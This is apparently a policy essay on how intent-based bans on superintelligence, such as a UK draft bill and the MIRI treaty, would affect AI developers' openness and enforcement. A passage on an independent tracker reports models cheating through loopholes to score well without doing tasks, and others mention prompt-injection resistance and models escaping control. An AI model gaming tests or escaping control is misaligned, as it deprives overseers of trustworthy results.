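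Judge Leonie Brinkema reached a similar conclusion in April 2025, when she ruled largely for the government in a case over Google's advertising technology. She wrote that Google's deletions and misuse of legal privilege might deserve sanctions, but that the surviving evidence was enough to find the company liable.

The government therefore proved both cases without the missing messages. In the search case, it could rely on Google's contracts with companies such as Apple and on the $26.3 billion Google paid in 2021 to be the default search engine. Google couldn't hide these contracts from the companies that had signed them, even if it deleted conversations about why it wanted them.

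An AI developer's chip purchases and training runs would be similarly hard to hide, but they are clearer evidence of what the developer did than of what it was trying to build. If a prosecutor had to prove an attempt to build superintelligence, a missing record of a conversation between executives could matter much more than it did in Google's cases.

Executives could also explain the goal to hundreds of engineers in a chat that is deleted the next day. If the company started deleting chats before it had reason to expect an investigation, it might not break any rule on preserving evidence. Investigators would then depend more on the engineers' memories and willingness to testify.

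### Why engineers avoided reading patents

A company that infringes an American patent must compensate the owner even if it didn't know the patent existed. Courts can award up to three times the ordinary damages, but they generally do so only when the infringement was willful. If the ordinary damages are $20 million, a company that knew about the patent could owe up to $60 million.

From 1983, the main appeals court for patent cases also required a company that knew of a patent to take care to find out whether it was infringing. This usually meant paying for a lawyer's opinion. A company whose engineers had never seen the patent had no such duty.

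Mark Lemley and Ragesh Tangri wrote in *Ending Patent Law's Willfulness Game* (2003) that lawyers advised companies to tell their engineers not to read patents, because reading them could create evidence that the company knew about them. In a report the same year, the Federal Trade Commission described testimony that some companies avoided reading competitors' patents for this reason. This undermined a major purpose of the patent system, which requires inventors to publish their inventions so that others can learn from them.

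The advice not to read patents was real, but two surveys don't show how much reading it prevented. In a 2003 survey by the economists Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson, about two-thirds of corporate patent managers disagreed that their company always searched for patents before starting research or product development. But searching takes time and money, so many companies might have skipped it even without the threat of higher damages. The law professor Lisa Larrimore Ouellette later surveyed nanotechnology researchers, including many at universities, and found that most had read patents.

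The law has since reduced some of the advantages of ignorance. In 2007, the appeals court dropped the duty to investigate and required patent owners to show at least objective recklessness to receive higher damages. A 2011 statute stopped patent owners from using a company's failure to get a lawyer's opinion as proof of willfulness.

That same year, the Supreme Court decided a case about a company that had copied a deep fryer. The company had asked a lawyer whether its product infringed any patents, but hadn't told him that it was a copy. The court held that willful blindness doesn't protect a company from liability for inducing others to infringe. A company is willfully blind if it believes that a fact is probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it.

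Knowledge became more important again in 2016, when the Supreme Court rejected the 2007 test as too rigid. A company's actual state of mind could now justify higher damages even if its lawyers later found a reasonable defense. Lower courts have since disagreed about whether a blanket policy against reading patents supports a claim of willful blindness. In 2019, a Texas judge allowed such a claim to proceed against the phone maker HTC partly because it had such a policy, but other judges have found general policies insufficient.

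### Whether to run an incriminating test

An AI laboratory faces a similar choice when it decides whether to test a model for dangerous abilities. A bad result could help the laboratory prevent harm, but would also prove the laboratory knew about the danger. Under the UK draft, courts would have to weigh any failure to act on test results.

Suppose Northern Labs suspects its new model has become dangerously good at hacking. If a test confirms this, the company will spend £300 million removing the ability, which will also eliminate the legal risk. If it skips the test and a court later convicts it, the fine will be £2 billion.

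If the model has the ability, skipping the test is cheaper as long as the chance of conviction is below 15%, because 15% of the £2 billion fine is £300 million. At a 5% chance, the expected fine is only £100 million. At 40%, it is £800 million, so testing is cheaper. The law can therefore encourage testing by raising the chance of conviction for companies that skip it.

The UK draft partly does this, because a developer can be reckless even if it never considered the risk. The American bill may offer more protection to a developer that avoids testing. American criminal law usually defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a risk, so a prosecutor would have to show that the developer was aware of it. Deliberate ignorance could count as awareness, but only if the developer already strongly suspected the risk, and one that stopped testing early enough might never suspect it.

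Developers have other reasons to test. They don't want their own models to attack them, and they need some results to show customers and to comply with California's reporting rules. They would probably be most tempted to skip tests that neither customers nor regulators expected, such as a test of whether an unreleased model could design its successor.

### Which conditions produce silence

Companies disclosed more when the law punished them for hiding something that would soon become public anyway. A manager can delay bad news about earnings, but the next quarterly report will usually reveal it, and shareholders can then ask what the manager knew and when. The risk of a lawsuit therefore gave managers more reason to warn shareholders early.

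Firms had more reason to avoid records when those records could only help the other side in a lawsuit and employees could easily work without them. Google's employees could still do their jobs after their chats disappeared, and an engineer could design a phone without reading patents. Courts eventually made both practices riskier, but only years after companies had adopted them.

An AI developer's statement that it wants to build superintelligence resembles an optimistic forecast more than a warning. It attracts investors and recruits, no law requires it, and it could later be used as evidence. Companies that had been sued made fewer statements of this kind. A developer that said nothing about its aim would face little of the pressure that made managers disclose bad earnings, because no quarterly report would reveal the aim.

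Liability could make developers more or less willing to warn about dangerous models. A developer might publish warnings early if courts treated prompt disclosure as evidence of care and punished concealment severely. If a warning mainly helped prosecutors prove recklessness, the developer would have more reason to keep quiet, especially about dangers that outsiders were unlikely to discover.

AI executives would probably react more strongly than the securities studies suggest. Schantl and Wagenhofer cite a study of American class action settlements from 2006 to 2012 in which individual directors and officers paid nothing in 98% of cases, and insurance covered the whole settlement in 58%. Insurance can't cover a prison sentence, so even a small chance of conviction could change what a chief executive was willing to write down.

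## Which developers gain when openness carries legal risk

A ban would make every developer more careful about what it wrote down, but developers that had already published a lot would start at a disadvantage. A competitor that had published less could gain without changing its behavior.

### Two laboratories doing the same work

Suppose Northern Labs and Southern Labs are training identical models in London when the UK draft becomes law. Northern has announced that it wants to build superintelligence and has published test results showing that its models are getting better at hacking. Southern has the same goal and the same results but has disclosed neither.

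The government would probably find it easier to investigate Northern first. Under clause 25 of ControlAI's draft, inspectors can visit large suppliers of computing power without suspecting an offense, because those suppliers have monitoring duties. The clause also mentions monitoring duties for developers, but the draft doesn't say what they are. The government may therefore need reasonable grounds to suspect an offense before it can inspect a laboratory that rents its chips. Northern's website provides those grounds, but for Southern the government would need a tip-off or a report from a supplier.

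Cost also gives an agency that wants convictions a reason to start with Northern. Suppose an investigation costs £10 million and has a 70% chance of leading to a conviction at Northern but a 30% chance at Southern. Each expected conviction then costs about £14 million at Northern and £33 million at Southern. An agency that mainly wanted to discover hidden work would start with Southern, because it would already know what Northern was doing.

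The gap narrows once both companies have inspectors on site. The inspectors can demand Southern's test results and run their own tests on its model, so a prosecutor could show that both companies had improved the same dangerous skill. Southern's aim would still be harder to prove, especially if its executives had only discussed it aloud.

Southern could benefit even if no court convicted Northern. If the Home Secretary suspended Northern's training for six months, Southern could use that time to finish its next model and hire some of Northern's engineers. After a conviction, the court would also have to confiscate Northern's model, leaving Southern with one fewer competitor.

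Lawyers at every other laboratory would study the first judgment. If it relied on Northern's speeches and published tests, they might conclude that Northern's mistake was making them public, even though its crime was the work. If it relied mainly on training records and chip rentals, they would see that silence offers less protection. Prosecuting Southern first would show this more clearly, but the case would take longer to build.

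OpenAI has already had a mild version of Northern's problem. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI was the only one of nine companies to disclose how outside testing of its models related to their use inside the company. It said outsiders had finished testing only after a period of broad internal use. The institute then advised OpenAI to assess the risks earlier. It didn't give this advice to the other eight companies, although some of them may test just as late or not at all.

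OpenAI also told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. The institute found no information on this subject for xAI or Mistral. A prosecutor could quote OpenAI's answer but would have no such statement from the other two companies.

### How widely disclosure varies

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition of an index by researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models and other universities, scores 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose, including information about training data, the model itself and its use after release. The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image generator Midjourney scored 14 each. Alibaba scored 26 and DeepSeek 32, even though both let anyone download their models.

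The average had been 58 a year earlier and 37 in 2023. Meta's score fell by 29 points between 2024 and 2025, and OpenAI's by 14. But the researchers also made several indicators stricter, so, as Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) warns, the fall should be interpreted carefully. A simpler sign of declining openness is that Anthropic and Mistral didn't submit their own reports in 2025, so the researchers had to compile reports for them. All nine companies scored in both years had submitted their own in 2024.

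All this happened without a ban on superintelligence. If companies disclosed less after a ban, that alone wouldn't prove that the ban was responsible.

The scores also reflect who a company's customers are. In Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosures about how they build their models. The results are already dated because they cover models such as OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3.

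The Future of Life Institute's index is more recent and covers safety practices as well as disclosure. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using a scale where an A is worth 4.0. They relied on public evidence and a survey, which five companies answered. Anthropic had the highest overall score at 2.66, and Mistral the lowest at 0.33. Between the previous edition, in December 2025, and this one, OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, xAI and DeepSeek fell from a D to an F, and Meta rose from a D to a D+.

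The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it and often can't distinguish a company that does little about safety from one that discloses little. It's also an interested party, because one of its ten indicators for information sharing is whether a company has endorsed the institute's own 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. Of the nine companies' chief executives, only Peng Zhang of the Chinese developer Z.ai had signed it. Z.ai has no published safety framework and received a D for information sharing.

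Neither index measures intent. A company could get a perfect transparency score without revealing what it hopes to build in ten years.

### Openness about aims and openness about risks

Developers often do only some of three things: announce their goal, warn of the danger and publish their tests. The objection to intent-based bans often makes people picture a conscientious laboratory that does all three. The table compares how six developers describe their goals with the Future of Life Institute's findings on what they disclose.

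| Developer | How its leaders describe the goal | Grade for information sharing | Published safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Powerful AI" | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | Superintelligence | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | AGI | B- | Yes |
| Meta | Superintelligence | D+ | Yes |
| Alibaba | ASI | D | No |
| Mistral | Its chief executive dismisses AGI | D- | No |

Alibaba is very open about its aim, but its leaders rarely discuss extreme risks in public. The company didn't answer the institute's survey, though reviewers credited it with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. Meta is just as open about its aim. It has promised to publish a description of how its models should behave but hadn't done so by June 2026.

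Anthropic avoids the word "superintelligence" and publishes much more. It was the only one of the nine companies to publish both the standing instructions it gives its models and a detailed account of how those models should behave. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at roughly 25%.

A developer can be open about risks by warning about AI in general or by publishing what it finds about its own models. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, told jurors in 2026 that AI "could kill us all", but xAI published no results on whether its models could automate AI research. His warning shows that he is worried, but it doesn't help anyone judge how dangerous xAI's own models are.

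The offenses in the UK draft depend on different evidence. If Alibaba did the work in Britain, its stated aim would be most useful for proving an intentional offense. Anthropic's warnings and test results would help mainly to prove recklessness, so removing the intentional offense from the bill would do little to protect the developers that publish the most about danger.

Some disclosures fit both categories, such as Anthropic's figure for how much of its research Claude leads.

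### Whether open developers are more careful

A ban that penalized openness would do more damage if the open developers were also the careful ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got the institute's three best grades for both information sharing and risk assessment, which suggests that they are. But the reviewers relied largely on what companies had published, so a company that tested thoroughly but kept the results private would have received poor grades for both.

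Tests by outsiders avoid this problem. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, measured how often models cheat by exploiting loopholes to get a good score without doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the best OpenAI model cheated 0.8% of the time, and two Anthropic models 4.1%. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9% of the time, which fits the idea that secretive companies are less careful. But Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time, even though Google DeepMind discloses far more than xAI.

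But Google's newer Gemini 4 Argon was the best at resisting hidden malicious instructions. So a company's openness may help predict how its models behave on average, but it's a poor guide to any particular one. These tests also measure only how finished models behave, and a careful developer would worry about more than that.

Published promises are weaker evidence than published tests that a developer is careful. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. Outsiders could notice because the companies had published the pledges, and a company that had never made one would have had none to weaken or abandon.

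### Listed, new and foreign developers

Some developers could stay silent about their plans more easily than others. Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, are publicly traded and must tell shareholders about serious risks to their business. A criminal ban on one of their main projects would probably qualify. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private in October 2026, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*, so they could explain their plans to investors privately.

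That doesn't make listed companies more open today. Anthropic and OpenAI both got better grades for information sharing than Meta, but much of what they publish is voluntary. The ban would give them another reason to stay private, since a company has to describe its business and risks in detail before it can sell shares to the public. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already suggested delaying the company's expected share sale, though his stated reason was to focus on safety.

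A laboratory founded after the ban would have an even bigger advantage. OpenAI can't withdraw its 2018 charter, while a new company could have its lawyers approve every description of its goal from the first day. The advantage would be greatest for founders with no public record of their own. If Northern's chief scientist left to start a company, a prosecutor could use her old speeches as evidence of what she was trying to build there.

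Foreign developers could gain the most. Under clause 38 of the UK draft, nobody commits an offense solely through activities carried out wholly abroad. Alibaba could therefore keep calling ASI its ultimate goal, as long as no substantial part of the work took place in Britain. A British laboratory that said the same thing while doing the same work would give prosecutors evidence.

Even if a developer moved its head office abroad, the law would still apply to anyone who directed or materially influenced its work in Britain. To decide who did, the court could consider who approved the funding, who could cancel the project, and who allocated its staff and chips. An American parent company that controlled the budget of a London laboratory could be liable even if none of its executives visited.

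The clause doesn't define "substantial". Suppose an American developer has 2,000 researchers, 40 of them in London. They make up only 2%, but if they design the training method for the whole company, a court might well consider their work substantial. The developer could remove most of this risk by moving the 40 jobs to California, and then talk about superintelligence as freely as before. A British start-up with all its staff in London would find it much harder to move.

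ControlAI has argued that American companies could respond to a domestic ban on new data centers by moving their work abroad. Its solution is an international prohibition on superintelligence, which the draft would require the Home Secretary to seek. Until other countries agreed, the companies that spoke most openly about building superintelligence might be those not subject to British law.

### How much credit a good record would earn

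Northern's public record could also help its defense. If the company had spent years warning about the dangers and publishing its precautions, a jury might struggle to believe it had been reckless. Precautions that Northern described publicly in 2025 would be more convincing than a memo that Southern produced after inspectors arrived.

The UK draft gives some credit for the precautions but none specifically for publishing them. Southern would get the same credit under clause 8(4) if it could prove that it had taken the same steps to prevent ASI. Under clause 7(3), a published safety framework is not a defense to the intentional offense.

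The judge would have more freedom when sentencing. Under clause 17(4), the court must consider steps to "prevent, limit or mitigate" the risk of developing, deploying or operating ASI. A plan for containing a superintelligent system might reduce the sentence, even though it would count for little or nothing under clause 8(4). The court must also consider the offender's role and seniority, which would count against the chief executives who make most of the public statements.

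Cooperation with enforcement authorities also counts in a company's favor, but a company can publish a great deal without cooperating with them. If Southern had kept quiet for years and then handed over everything on the day inspectors arrived, it could claim this credit as easily as Northern. The draft also calls for a self-reporting scheme but leaves ministers to write the rules.

Read literally, clause 17(4) requires the court to consider precautions and cooperation at sentencing only for offenses in Part 2 of the draft, which covers developing, deploying and operating ASI. The offense of pursuing automated AI research is in Part 3, so the court wouldn't have to consider them there, although a judge probably would anyway.

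A lighter sentence might not make up for a higher chance of conviction. Suppose the government investigates both companies, Northern still has a 70% chance of conviction and Southern a 30% chance, and the maximum fine for each is £2 billion. If the judge would impose the maximum, Northern's expected fine is £1.4 billion and Southern's is £600 million. For Northern to be no worse off than Southern, the judge would have to cut its fine by about 57%, to £857 million, while giving Southern no reduction.

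## What stated aims add to enforcement

The main argument for an intent-based ban is that it lets a government step in before a dangerous system exists. That benefit could justify some loss of openness if it is large enough. Its size depends mostly on what the government could prove without a stated aim and on how long developers' old statements remain useful as evidence.

### Acting before there is a system to test

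Suppose Northern Labs decides in January to build superintelligence and orders the chips. It trains a model from July to December and tests it the following January. A government enforcing a purely capability-based ban would have no finished system to test during that first year. With an intent-based ban, it could act as soon as the company ordered the chips, if it could prove what they were for.

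Acting early matters because a trained model is much harder to contain than a planned one. Thieves could copy its weights. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, also point out that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people run it as well as what they train. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear. A government that waits for proof of them may wait too long.

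How early a prosecutor could act depends on the charge. Clause 7 of the UK draft covers "activities designed to develop" ASI, so ordering chips might be enough. Under the US bill, a prosecutor might have to wait until training was about to begin, because a charge of attempt usually requires a substantial step toward the crime.

Requiring proof of aim can also make a ban narrower. A purely intent-based ban would not cover a company that trains an enormous model to design drugs, because the company has no prohibited aim. Under a limit on computing power, the same company would need an exemption.

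A limit on computing power could also miss a small team that found a way to build superintelligence with only a few chips. Scher and colleagues admit that their proposal would fail if someone succeeded with a method that needed far less computing power than today's. An intent-based ban would apply to the team whatever method it used, although the government would still have to find the team.

Finally, a public statement is easy to collect. To show that a half-trained model is on the way to superintelligence, a prosecutor would need months of testing and agreement among experts. A developer's own announcement of what it is doing isn't conclusive, but it gives the prosecutor a place to start.

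These advantages matter less under clause 7 of the UK draft than under a purely intent-based law, because a prosecutor could charge a developer with recklessness instead.

### The dispute over bans defined by outcome

The lawyer who proposed strict liability on LessWrong also thinks that many proposed bans would apply too late. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* criticizes proposals that define AGI as whatever AI companies build that could lead to human extinction. If a court could recognize the prohibited system only by its result, it could not enforce the ban before the extinction happened.

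She wants an AGI ban modelled on nuclear treaties, which set limits on specific materials and equipment, such as 8 kg of plutonium or a missile that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. She suggests thresholds for an AI's abilities, such as copying itself, acquiring resources on a large scale or systematically deceiving people, though only as illustrations.

Her point about timing is decisive only against a law that applies after the harm has occurred. Both "could lead to extinction" and the definition in clause 3 of the UK draft describe an ability, which a prosecutor can in principle prove before anyone uses it. In practice this would be difficult, because the most convincing proof that a system can overcome the armed forces is that it has done so, and a developer could dispute any milder test. Proving the developer's aim avoids this problem, because the prosecutor doesn't have to show what any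 existing system can do.

Under the strict liability the lawyer describes, however, a developer's aims would not matter. She compares it to American export law, which punishes companies for supplying restricted software without a license, whatever they intended. She also expected an AGI ban to resemble the EU AI Act, with fines that companies could treat as a cost of doing business. The two 2026 bills don't fit that prediction, since both include prison sentences for executives and apply to development as well as sale.

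She was partly answering *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, which asked how a law would define "trying to write an AGI" and whether a fuzzy definition would matter, since the legal system already uses many. She answers that society survives when a court confuses murder with manslaughter, but might not survive an AGI ban that companies could mostly avoid.

One commenter objected that most proposals he had heard already used limits on computing power or chips. She conceded that her claim had been too broad and said she had meant how campaigners talk. Another commenter argued for starting with an overly broad definition and narrowing it as knowledge improves, because the industry might become harder to regulate while everyone waited for a precise one.

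A third commenter proposed treating every system as AGI unless its developer could verify that it could not be AGI. Someone replied that, by that logic, a glass of tap water would count as a nuclear weapon. Others pointed out that most objects are easy to rule out as nuclear weapons because physicists know how much material a bomb needs, but nobody knows the equivalent amount for AGI.

Precise rules can also restrict the wrong things. One commenter argued that the American ban on assault weapons restricted some rifles largely for their military appearance while leaving more powerful hunting rifles legal.

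A commenter who works in Tokyo defended vague rules, saying that Japan's tax authority deters companies from approaching the legal limit by keeping it unclear and punishing bad faith. The lawyer doubted that this would work for multinational AI companies, which could move their riskiest projects abroad. Vague rules would also suit criminal law poorly, because people need to know in advance what they could be imprisoned for.

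The best argument for using aims is that legislators can describe the goal of superintelligence even though they can't list the technical steps toward it with any confidence. One comment, which doesn't mention intent-based laws, notes that the leaders of several AI companies have said they plan to build superintelligence this decade, but that nobody yet knows how. A law against pursuing that goal would still apply if developers found an unexpected route.

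### How the MIRI treaty avoids proving aims

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement between countries, led by the United States and China, that relies mainly on limiting computing power and research. They would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They chose the number of computing operations as a substitute because inspectors can measure it.

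| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in advance, and developers may use only approved methods |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited without a special exemption |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on an existing model | Prohibited without a special exemption |

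Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and almost two years to perform 10²⁴. Under the agreement, any larger group of chips would have to be in a declared facility where inspectors could monitor it, so a developer with unmonitored chips could break the 10²⁴ limit only very slowly.

Article I of the agreement says countries may not "seek to develop" ASI, which Article II defines as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that capability, so Article II also requires everyone to assume that AI development is aimed at ASI if it breaks the training limits without authorization.

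This rule would apply equally to Northern Labs and Southern Labs. Even if Southern produced ten years of memos about office software, the inspectors could ignore them. The agreement would bind countries rather than companies, so each country would have to decide in its own criminal law whether an individual could argue against the assumption.

Fixed limits also cover accidents, which a purely intent-based ban would miss. The international protocol on blinding laser weapons prohibits the use of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. Scher and colleagues wanted stronger language than this in their proposal because a developer might create superintelligence without meaning to.

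But the limits would affect a lot of ordinary work. The prohibition begins at a hundredth of the computing power threshold in California's SB 53. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in 2025, used about three times the permitted amount. A developer training a model with as little as a hundredth of the permitted maximum would have to give inspectors supervised access to all its code and data.

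The agreement also restricts research, because better methods would otherwise make the training limits obsolete. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 81 in four years, so a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 1.2 × 10²², just above the point where monitoring begins.

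Researchers could no longer freely improve the training of general-purpose AI or design more efficient AI chips. An international body would decide which research in these areas to ban and which to monitor. Countries would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the banned research. A university lecturer who showed her students a cheaper way to train a language model could be in breach, even if she had never thought about superintelligence. Research on specific applications, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, would remain legal if it didn't advance AI's general abilities.

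Officials could check that researchers complied by interviewing them, monitoring where they worked and placing auditors inside companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that around 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. They acknowledge that governments could misuse these powers and that the agreement would sacrifice useful AI, but they think the race toward superintelligence carries greater risks of extinction and concentrated power, the two dangers that matter most to them.

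In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) called verifying a research ban "pretty tough" and one of the plan's big uncertainties. He also noted that American courts have never clearly settled whether the government can ban such research without violating free speech.

The plan's limits on computing power can be enforced without asking what a developer is trying to build, but its limits on research can't avoid that question completely. Scher imagines inspectors interviewing someone who has left an AI company and says her start-up is building a permitted product. The inspectors would want to know whether that is true, which is close to asking what she is trying to build.

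An intent-based ban would leave the lecturer and the chip designer alone. That's an advantage over the treaty, but only if the government has good enough evidence to tell them apart from people pursuing superintelligence.

### How long old statements keep their value

Some of that evidence already exists, and developers can't erase it by taking down their essays about superintelligence, because newspapers, archives and competitors have kept copies.

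A new ban generally can't punish work that was legal when a company did it. The US Constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights both forbid retroactive criminal laws. But a prosecutor can use a statement from before the ban to explain work done afterwards. If Northern announced a five-year program to build superintelligence, and the same team continued it after the ban began, the announcement would still be good evidence of what the team was doing.

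A company's announcement that it aims to build superintelligence would be much weaker evidence of its current aim if its program had changed since. Suppose 12 companies announced the aim before the ban, and eight abandoned it when the ban began. Based on the announcement alone, there is only a one in three chance that a given company is still pursuing superintelligence. Now suppose that all four companies still pursuing it, and one of the eight that stopped, keep training models to design better AI. Four of the five companies doing this training are still pursuing superintelligence. That might justify an inspection, but it isn't proof beyond reasonable doubt.

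Warnings should remain useful as evidence longer than stated aims. A company can give up a goal, but it can't plausibly claim to have forgotten a danger it described in detail. If Northern published a warning in 2026 that better hacking skills could let a model escape the company's control, a prosecutor could still cite it in 2030 to show what the company knew. Under the UK draft, old statements would therefore help prove the reckless offense for longer than they would help prove the intentional one.

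The archive will also cover a shrinking share of the work. Suppose that when a ban begins, developers have publicly described the aims of eight major projects. If they replace half of the projects each year and describe the new ones more carefully, the old statements will cover four of the eight current projects after one year and one after three. The archive may contain nothing about companies founded after the ban.

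Parliament and Congress debate bills in public, so a developer that expected a ban to pass could word its statements more carefully well before the ban took effect.

The gain from past statements is therefore largely one-time. It would be most useful in the first year or two, when the government had to decide which companies to inspect. After that, prosecutors would depend more on leaks, internal documents and founders who kept talking publicly about their aims.

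### Whether an aim is harder to pursue in silence

Supporters of an intent-based ban could accept all this and still welcome the silence, because it might slow the work down. Scher and colleagues expect their research ban to discourage people in a similar way, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

Secrecy would also make the remaining staff less effective. Suppose ten executives at Northern want superintelligence but tell their 300 engineers that the goal is to improve an office assistant. The engineers will spend some of their time on better spreadsheets and cheaper customer support to meet that goal. The executives can redirect them, but each unexplained order gives the engineers more reason to wonder what the company is doing. Investors would ask similar questions about a huge training run that did little for the product.

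Experiments on cartels offer some evidence on how much open communication matters. Companies that want to keep prices high together face a similar problem, because antitrust law makes it dangerous to discuss their plan. Economists can recreate this situation in a laboratory by paying participants to play competing companies and controlling whether they may talk to each other.

Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, used markets in which companies compete by setting prices. To see why collusion is difficult, suppose four companies have no costs and share 100 customers, each willing to pay up to $10. If all four charge $10, each earns $250 per round. A company that cuts its price to $9 attracts every customer and earns $900. If the others then cut their prices to almost nothing, that company has gained $650 once but loses $250 in every later round, so it is still ahead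 after two later rounds and behind after three.

With only two companies, each earns $500 by cooperating. A company that cheats gains $400 but has lost more than that after a single round. Two companies may therefore keep prices high without communicating, while four would benefit from being able to make promises and threats.

Fonseca and Normann compared markets of different sizes, with and without communication. Talking increased profits for any number of companies, but the gain was largest in medium-sized markets. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, ran experiments in which two, four or six companies chose how much to produce instead of what to charge. They also found that, without talking, two companies could collude more easily than larger groups.

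The kind of communication also matters. Freitag, Roux and Thoni (2020) found that prices rose only slightly when companies exchanged hard information, which others can verify, but substantially when they exchanged soft information, which others have to take on trust. A statement of aims is soft information, so this result supports the idea that losing it could seriously damage a joint project.

The closest parallel to an intent-based ban is an experiment in which participants could still talk but risked a penalty for colluding. *Choosing between explicit cartel formation and tacit collusion* used machine learning to sort their chat messages by topic. Under sanctions, participants were significantly less likely to discuss price fixing explicitly, and average prices were lower when their messages were less explicit. Further analysis suggested that the risk of a fine only partly explained why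 sanctions worked.

Together, these experiments make it plausible that silence would slow some developers down. But the participants play for small sums over a short time, while an AI company has years to develop a code that outsiders don't understand. The experiments also measure cooperation between rivals tempted to cheat each other, whereas a laboratory's engineers share an employer who can pay them, promote them and tell them what to do.

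Two of the findings suggest that silence would do less harm to the leading AI companies. Collusion without communication is easiest in the smallest groups, and only a few executives need to share the real aim. Participants who have already coordinated may also not need to keep talking. *SEMINAR 12 March 2012* (2012), a Copenhagen Business School notice that summarizes a study by Fonseca and Normann, reports that companies continued to collude successfully after the researchers disabled communication. Employees who have heard for years that their company is building superintelligence might likewise not need to hear it again.

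The Manhattan Project shows how far an organization can get without telling most of its staff the goal. Tens of thousands of people worked at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, during the Second World War, and most of them didn't know they were enriching uranium for a bomb. Unlike a private laboratory, the project had workers with wartime reasons not to ask about the goal and a government that paid for the work without expecting a profit.

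Scher notes that more powerful AI is both more useful and more dangerous, whereas nuclear power and nuclear weapons are easier to tell apart. An enrichment plant that hid its purpose would have to explain why it needed weapons-grade uranium, but an AI laboratory could sell a model that writes better code and use the same model to speed up its own research. Investors would fund this work even if nobody mentioned superintelligence.

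Secrecy would therefore probably slow new and unprofitable projects most. It could also make the projects that continued more dangerous. An engineer who believes she is building an office assistant won't test whether it could design its successor, and a safety team that doesn't know the real goal can't warn anyone about it. If the ban delayed a project by six months but removed most of its internal critics, the public might not be safer.

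### When a company exaggerates its aim

A company can also claim to be pursuing superintelligence when it isn't. For example, a start-up that adapts other companies' models for accountants might use the word in a presentation to attract investors.

Suppose 50 companies tell investors that they are building superintelligence, but only three have the staff and chips to make a serious attempt. If the government investigated all 50 because of what they said, 47 of the investigations would be wasted. Now suppose it first checked how much computing power each company rented and found that four, including the three serious ones, had enough for a large training run. It could then investigate only those four, and three of the investigations would be worthwhile.

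A company accused under the ban could say that it had only been boasting. That would mean admitting that it misled its investors, which can itself be penalized. In March 2024, for example, two American investment advisers paid a total of $400,000 to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI. But most executives would much rather pay a fine for exaggerating than face life in prison for building ASI, so a prosecutor should expect to hear this defense often, sometimes from executives who are telling the truth.

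Other companies might sincerely intend to build superintelligence but have no chance of succeeding, such as one with ten people and 16 chips. English law allows a court to convict someone of attempting a crime that was impossible to commit, and a literal reading of clause 7 could also cover such a company, since it would be engaging in activities designed to develop ASI. A conviction would do little for public safety and might lead more capable developers to keep quiet about their aims.

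Courts would therefore need evidence of conduct to support a statement. An inspector could check whether the accounting start-up trains its own models, what it rewards them for and how it spends its money. If the findings all pointed to accounting software, the presentation should count for very little. If the start-up had spent most of its money on a model that designs other models, the presentation would help explain why.

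A boastful presentation also shouldn't be enough for the Home Secretary to suspend a start-up's work under clause 26 of the UK draft, because the clause separately requires a material risk. A company that only adapts accounting software could give her its computing bills as evidence that its work poses no such risk.

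## Rules that could keep the evidence and protect open disclosure

Legislators could keep intent in a superintelligence ban and still limit the damage to openness. They could reduce the legal risk that a statement adds, make silence riskier, or collect evidence that doesn't depend on what developers say. The UK draft does a little of each, but it is much better at collecting evidence than at protecting people who speak.

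### Evidence the government could collect for itself

Suppose Southern Labs never mentions superintelligence. Inspectors test its last two models and find that the older one can break into 5 of 100 practice networks and the newer one into 30. Under clause 8(2) of ControlAI's draft, a court would then presume that Southern's work carried a substantial risk of developing ASI. The prosecutor would still have to prove the rest of the reckless offense, but wouldn't need a statement from Southern's chief executive.

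If the government could get such results at every laboratory, developers would gain less from staying silent. But models that write better code also tend to get better at hacking, so the presumption would cover many companies with no interest in superintelligence.

Northern Labs' published test results could trigger the presumption too, which puts it at a disadvantage unless inspectors also visit Southern. Ministers could use clause 13 to give every large developer monitoring duties, so that inspectors could visit both companies on the same schedule under clause 25.

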